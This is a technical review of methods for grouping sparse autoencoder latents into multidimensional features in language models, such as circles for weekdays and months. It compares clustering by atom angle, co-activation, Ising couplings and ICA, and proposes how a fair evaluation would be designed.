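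Grouping depends less on whether atoms span or tile a feature than on whether each atom belongs to only one feature. Latents that tile a circle can still form a group if none responds to anything else. Michaud and colleagues assume in their model that each latent belongs to only one feature, but the sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee it.

As with two single directions, one atom can represent a pair of points, one on each of two circles, when both features are present. For circles of radius one in perpendicular planes, this gives a sparsity penalty of 1.41, while coding the circles separately gives at least 2, however finely the SAE tiles each one. This reduction of 0.59 is larger than the 0.27 reduction from replacing a cross with an infinitely fine tiling of one circle. The incentive to tile is therefore stronger across features than within one, at least on inputs where both features occur.

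The number of atoms limits how far a dictionary can cover combinations of features. For two circular features with 24 tiles each, coding them separately takes 48 atoms, but covering every combination takes 576, each useful only when both features are present. Combined atoms should therefore be most common for features that often occur together. Some SAEs reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of landmark points. Bhalla and colleagues prove that in these SAEs, accurate landmarks for a sum of two manifolds must represent combinations of the two rather than either manifold by itself.

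The line-breaking study may contain a real example. Three of its features were active over roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters. One responded at all line widths, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line. The last two combine the character count with a second quantity, so a program that assigns every latent to exactly one group would misplace part of what they represent.

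### Which assumptions of the theorem are lost

The proof of the separation theorem relies on an orthogonal matrix between sources and components, which can't exist when there are more latents than dimensions. Minimizing only the sum of the latents' entropies could make them all point in the same direction, the one with the lowest entropy. An SAE avoids this because it has to reconstruct the data, but the theorem doesn't cover an objective that trades reconstruction against sparsity.

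The number of latents in an SAE group also doesn't indicate how many dimensions the feature has. In ICA, the number of components equals the number of source dimensions, so a group of five components has five dimensions. The researcher chooses the width of an SAE, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this width from the unknown number of features. A group of five SAE latents may span five dimensions or tile a circle.

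Because SAE codes are nonnegative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a single independent source s that takes both signs, one for max(s, 0) and one for max(−s, 0). These latents are never active together, so they depend on each other, with a correlation of −0.47 if s is Gaussian. Even a one-dimensional source therefore becomes a group. Ordinary correlation can reveal such a pair, but it can't reveal dependence between ICA components because whitening makes them uncorrelated.

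An SAE's design can also create dependence between features that are independent in the data. Keeping only the K largest latents makes them dependent, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, because one latent can enter the code only if another leaves it. With 32,768 latents, this hardly affects an average pair, but two latents that are often both near the cutoff may become clearly dependent. ICA has no comparable effect, because each component is a fixed linear function of the data.

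An SAE may not handle a feature well even if the feature meets the entropy condition. The ring meets it in every direction, yet an SAE may give the ring four atoms or dozens, depending on the penalty, the number of active latents, how much the ring's radius varies and how often the feature occurs.

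## Grouping the latents of trained sparse autoencoders

An SAE may use four atoms for a circle or several dozen, so the number of latents that belong together isn't known in advance. In 2024, Engels and colleagues dealt with this by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. They argued that a large SAE should learn many atoms for a circular feature, since the sparsity penalty discourages using the same two atoms for every point on the circle. Each atom would then have close neighbors, so linking every pair whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and following the chains of links should put the whole circle in one cluster.

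On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, spectral clustering separated an SAE's 64 latents almost perfectly into one cluster per circle. However, each data point came from only one circle, so training did not favor atoms that combine the two, which are the hardest kind to group.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used an existing SAE with about 25,000 latents and divided its atoms into 1,000 clusters. Their own SAEs for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents each, too many for spectral clustering, so they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbors, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took the connected components as clusters. This produced about 2,700 clusters for one layer.

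They then plotted what each cluster reconstructs by itself, skipping activations on which none of its latents was active. The axes were the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. The first component usually showed how strongly the feature was present, and the circle appeared in the second and third, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 clusters from GPT-2 and 2,000 from Mistral. They found circles for the weekdays and months in both models, and one for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. In Mistral, the word "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found no other clearly irreducible feature in Mistral. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

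### Two tests of irreducibility

They also wanted to find such clusters without looking at every plot, so they turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores. The separability index is the minimum mutual information over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line. They set the band's half-width to a tenth of the root-mean-square distance of all points from that line. If the mixture index is high, a one-dimensional feature may account for many of the points.

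An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A random ranking would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of placing all three in the top 28, so the scores are informative. But it is unclear whether the other 25 clusters in the top 28 are real features that nobody has interpreted. Combining the scores in another way moved the months to 105th place.

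Neither score reliably distinguishes a continuous ring from a few separate points. An evenly spread circle has a mixture index of about 0.22. Seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon have an index of 0.29, because a line can pass through two of the seven. Their separability index is high too, since one coordinate always gives a lot of information about the other. Under a literal reading of the definition, the seven points are even reducible, because two of them form a lower-dimensional part that never occurs together with the rest.

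### Whether the model uses the circle

A cluster can have a neat shape that the model never uses, so Engels and colleagues gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed the activations while the models solved them. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 similar problems about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has circles for both weekdays and months.

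To change the day, the researchers used prompts with known weekdays to fit a linear map from the activation at the weekday token to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to another day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model answers as though the prompt had named the other day, the plane of the circle contains enough information for the task. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

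These planes came from labeled prompts, but in one experiment the researchers used the plane of the weekday cluster they had found in a Mistral SAE. They measured the model's raw score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means success. At layer 8, where they had trained the SAE, the cluster's plane gave −2.01 and the plane fitted to labeled prompts gave −2.58. When they applied both planes at layer 6, the cluster's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted one gave 0.03.

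This is good evidence that grouping after training can find a subspace that the model uses. The result isn't fully unsupervised, because the researchers chose the cluster and its two principal components by eye and used labels to place the days around the circle. They also compared the cluster's plane only with fitted planes, not with the plane of a random cluster.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) weakens the evidence that the circle represents time continuously. That evidence came from Engels and colleagues, who observed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday. The same shifts appear in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighboring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts.

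They then changed the activation of the weekday in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to a neighboring day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the ring, in the direction that separates late from early prompts, moved the prediction by one to two hours. A change of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect, so size alone doesn't explain the larger shift.

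Steering around the ring at an early layer also changed the output in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are already discrete, so colors or temperatures may behave differently. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who report that a model can represent a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

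The weekday cluster is still meaningful, since its plane shows which day it is. But if there are only seven states, an SAE with one latent per day may describe the model's representation quite well, because there is no continuous curve to break up.

### Why the angle between atoms is a poor guide

Clustering by cosine similarity fails if the SAE spans a feature with few atoms. Two perpendicular atoms can span a plane, but their cosine is zero, as for two unrelated features. In a cross of four atoms, opposite atoms have a cosine of −1. The threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so atoms evenly spaced around a circle centered at the origin form a chain only if there are at least six of them.

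The weekday cluster may have been an easy case because of its cone shape. Suppose that half of each atom's squared length lies along the shared direction that shows the strength of the feature. Two atoms an angle δ apart on the circle then have a cosine of

½ + ½ cos δ.

The similarity is 0.5 for atoms a quarter turn apart and zero for opposite atoms, so even four atoms would be similar enough to link. The atoms may have clustered because of their shared direction rather than the circle itself. A feature without such a direction would be harder to find.

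Tiling also causes problems because atoms on distant parts of a curve need not be similar. A method that compares directions therefore depends on an unbroken chain of atoms between them. If one atom is missing, the curve may split into two clusters. An atom that combines two features can also merge their clusters.

The angles also depend on the SAE's training. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned SAEs with 65,536 latents, with a penalty on the squared inner products between atoms. They then inserted the SAE into Gemma 2 2B and adapted the language model to it. Stronger penalties made the atoms closer to perpendicular, but the model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics did not change significantly. SAEs with quite different angles can therefore support the same task. Since Miller and colleagues also changed the language model and intervened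 only on single latents, their results don't show how well clustering would have worked on the new atoms.

### Latents that are active together

Another method groups latents by when they are active instead of by the directions of their atoms. Latents that span a feature should be active at the same time, even if their atoms point in different directions. Engels and colleagues suggested using the larger of the cosine similarity and the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

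Raw co-activation is also misleading in other ways, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. A latent that is active on nearly every token co-occurs with every other latent. Two latents can also co-occur because their concepts appear in the same texts. Suppose a latent C marks texts about the weather and is active on 10% of tokens. On those tokens, latents A for temperature and B for wind are each active half of the time, independently of each other. Elsewhere each is active 2% of the time. B is then active on 37% of the tokens where A is active, compared with 7% of all tokens, although A and B are related only through the topic.

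Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model to separate direct from indirect dependence. Physicists developed it to describe magnets, and neuroscientists have applied it to groups of neurons. The method first reduces each latent to a number sᵢ, which is 1 if the latent is active and −1 if it isn't. It then fits the distribution

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when latents i and j are independent once one knows the state of all the others.

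Computing the full distribution would require a sum over every possible pattern of activity. The method avoids this by predicting each latent from the rest. In this model, the probability that latent i is active is

1 / (1 + exp(−2hᵢ − 2Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)),

which has the form of a logistic regression. A penalty keeps weak couplings at zero. Finally, a program looks for groups of latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative, and a separate check asks whether the codes in each group vary mainly in a few directions.

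In the weather example, A and B each have a coupling of 0.97 with C, the latent for the topic, and none with each other. If the dictionary lacked C, A and B would have a coupling of 0.63, and the model would represent their dependence as direct. Even with C in the dictionary, all three could end up in one group because C is strongly coupled to both A and B.

ISA would put temperature and wind in one group if they tend to occur in the same texts, because it treats dependence caused by a shared topic like any other dependence. Interpretability researchers want a narrower kind of group, whose members describe one concept, and statistical dependence alone isn't enough to determine where the concept ends.

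### What the sign of a coupling shows

Bhalla and colleagues use the signs of the couplings to tell how an SAE represents a feature. If a few latents span the feature, they should be active together and have positive couplings. If the latents tile it and only one is active at a time, the couplings should be negative. Dilution should produce a mixture of both signs. To summarize a group, they average the signs over all pairs of latents, which gives 1 for pure spanning and −1 for pure tiling. They also compare the number of latents with the dimension of the feature.

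Nonnegative codes complicate this. In a cross with 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature, the latents at opposite ends of an axis exclude each other, while latents on different axes occur together. If the feature is only sometimes present, the average sign is

(2d − 3) / (2d − 1),

or 0.33 for a circle and 0.6 for a sphere in three dimensions. For a single direction with two opposite latents it is −1, the value for pure tiling, although the pair spans the direction completely. The signs are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions.

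Negative couplings are also hard to estimate for rare latents. If two independent latents are each active on one token in a thousand, both are active on about one token in a million, so never seeing them active together would be surprising only after about three million tokens. For latents active on one token in ten thousand, it would take about 300 million. Many unrelated latents also exclude each other, because a latent for the word "Monday" and one for "banana" can't both respond to the current word. Exclusion is therefore weaker evidence than co-activation that two latents belong to one feature.

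A full dictionary also has far more couplings than Bhalla and colleagues' artificial experiment, whose 512 latents form about 131,000 pairs. A dictionary of 32,768 latents forms about 537 million pairs.

### Five scores and the recovered groups

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler scores on latents from their Llama SAEs: the cosine similarity of the atoms, the probability that one latent is active when the other is, the correlation of the latents' strengths, and their pointwise mutual information. The last is the logarithm of how many times more often two latents are active together than they would be if they were independent. A good score should be high for two latents in the same manifold and low for two in different manifolds.

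The Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed. But the test covered only three manifolds (colors, weekdays and temperature), with three latents each. That gives 36 pairs of latents, nine of them within a manifold. The researchers judged the result from a plot and did not compute an error rate.

The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the top three latents for each manifold with their supervised procedure. This appears to be the greedy selection from their reconstruction tests, which favors atoms that point in different directions. A fairer sample would include all latents that respond to a manifold, including near-duplicates that are easy to find by cosine similarity.

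The conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model, even though it can detect latents that are active together but not latents that exclude each other. This suggests that the chosen latents often overlapped, and that a simple count may be enough in such cases. Any advantage of the Ising model would have to appear on manifolds whose tiles are rarely active together.

Once a group is known, researchers can recover the shape of the feature in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues got the clearest pictures of weekdays and colors by projecting the activations onto the span of the group's atoms. Decoding only the group's latents, as Engels and colleagues had done, was less faithful, probably because it loses information when a latent falls below its threshold. Projection avoids this loss but can pick up other features that overlap the same space.

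They then ran the whole procedure without labels on an SAE with 32,768 latents. They found separate groups for temperature, colors and political bias, three of the nine concepts for which they had prepared data. They also found a group they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They present this as a way to generate hypotheses. They don't report what share of the latents ended up in the right group. Their steering experiments didn't test the recovered groups, because they followed curves through averages of labeled activations.

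Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several features blur the pattern of co-activation. They regard it as the best available tool until someone develops a method that learns whole manifolds directly.

### ICA on language model activations

One could also skip the SAE and start with ICA, as in the original two-step procedure. Liu and Han showed that this first step is practical for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Standard FastICA often fails on these models' activations because a few very large activations dominate the fit and a few components keep changing between iterations. With a million activations per layer, standard FastICA met the strict convergence criterion on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers.

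Liu and Han scaled every activation to length one before whitening. They accepted a fit if 95% of the components had converged, and otherwise tried again with fewer components. These changes raised the number of usable layers to 10. The rescaling should also help with grouping, because it removes shared variations in strength that would make every pair of components look dependent.

In a subspace that is almost rotationally symmetric, every set of axes fits the data about equally well, so an ICA program may take a long time to settle on one. Some of the slow components that look like failures of convergence might therefore belong to features with several dimensions. This is speculative, but one could test it by checking whether these components depend on each other and span the same subspace in different runs.

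ICA was competitive with public SAEs at predicting a concept from a few components. It did better than they did when Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of components to disturb one concept and leave others intact. The two methods find rather different directions, and the typical best cosine of 0.42 to 0.44 is too low to be explained by a different choice of axes within a shared plane. A cross of atoms could give a best cosine this low only if the features had at least six dimensions. More likely, many ICA components mix several features, because there are too few components for each feature to have its own.

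A better comparison would measure how much of each ICA component lies in the space spanned by a group of SAE atoms. Liu and Han compared single directions. It is unclear whether anyone has grouped the ICA components of a language model. The search for groups would be fairly small, since GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations give at most 294,528 pairs of components.

### What a fair test would need

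Artificial data remain the best way to count grouping errors, because the true groups are known. The features should differ in frequency and sometimes occur together, unlike the two circles of Engels and colleagues. It would also help to include a few pairs of separate features that tend to appear in the same samples, since a method that merges such a pair has detected their dependence but has not recovered the intended features. The score should compare the whole grouping with the true one and correct for chance agreement, so that many bad clusters aren't overlooked because a few look good.

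For real models, researchers should choose the similarity score, the threshold and the groups on one set of texts and evaluate them on another. Gupta and colleagues did something similar when they fitted the weekday plane to a third of their excerpts and analyzed the remaining 32,799. Using separate texts matters even more for a newly discovered group, because researchers have guessed its meaning from the examples that led to its discovery.

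A causal test should then check whether the group is necessary and sufficient for the model to represent the concept. Removing the group's subspace should damage predictions about the concept and leave others mostly unchanged, as Gurnee and colleagues found for the character count in line breaking. Keeping the subspace and replacing the rest of the activation with its average should preserve the concept, as in Engels and colleagues' experiments with weekdays. If the group is claimed to represent a continuous quantity, moving along it should change the output gradually, and ordinary text should produce activations that fall between the known examples.

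Each result needs a comparison with random groups of the same size whose latents are active about as often, since frequently active latents explain more of an activation regardless of what they represent. In steering experiments, the change made using a random group should be as large as the change made using the real group. Clusters of atoms that point in similar directions but are otherwise unrelated would be a stricter control, because they would test whether the grouping captures anything beyond the angles between atoms.

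A flat dictionary grouped after training should be compared with a dictionary trained with groups, such as SASA, that has the same number of atoms, the same training data and a similar reconstruction error. As in Lahat's comparison, the flat dictionary should also be grouped using the true or labeled features, to separate clustering errors from training errors.
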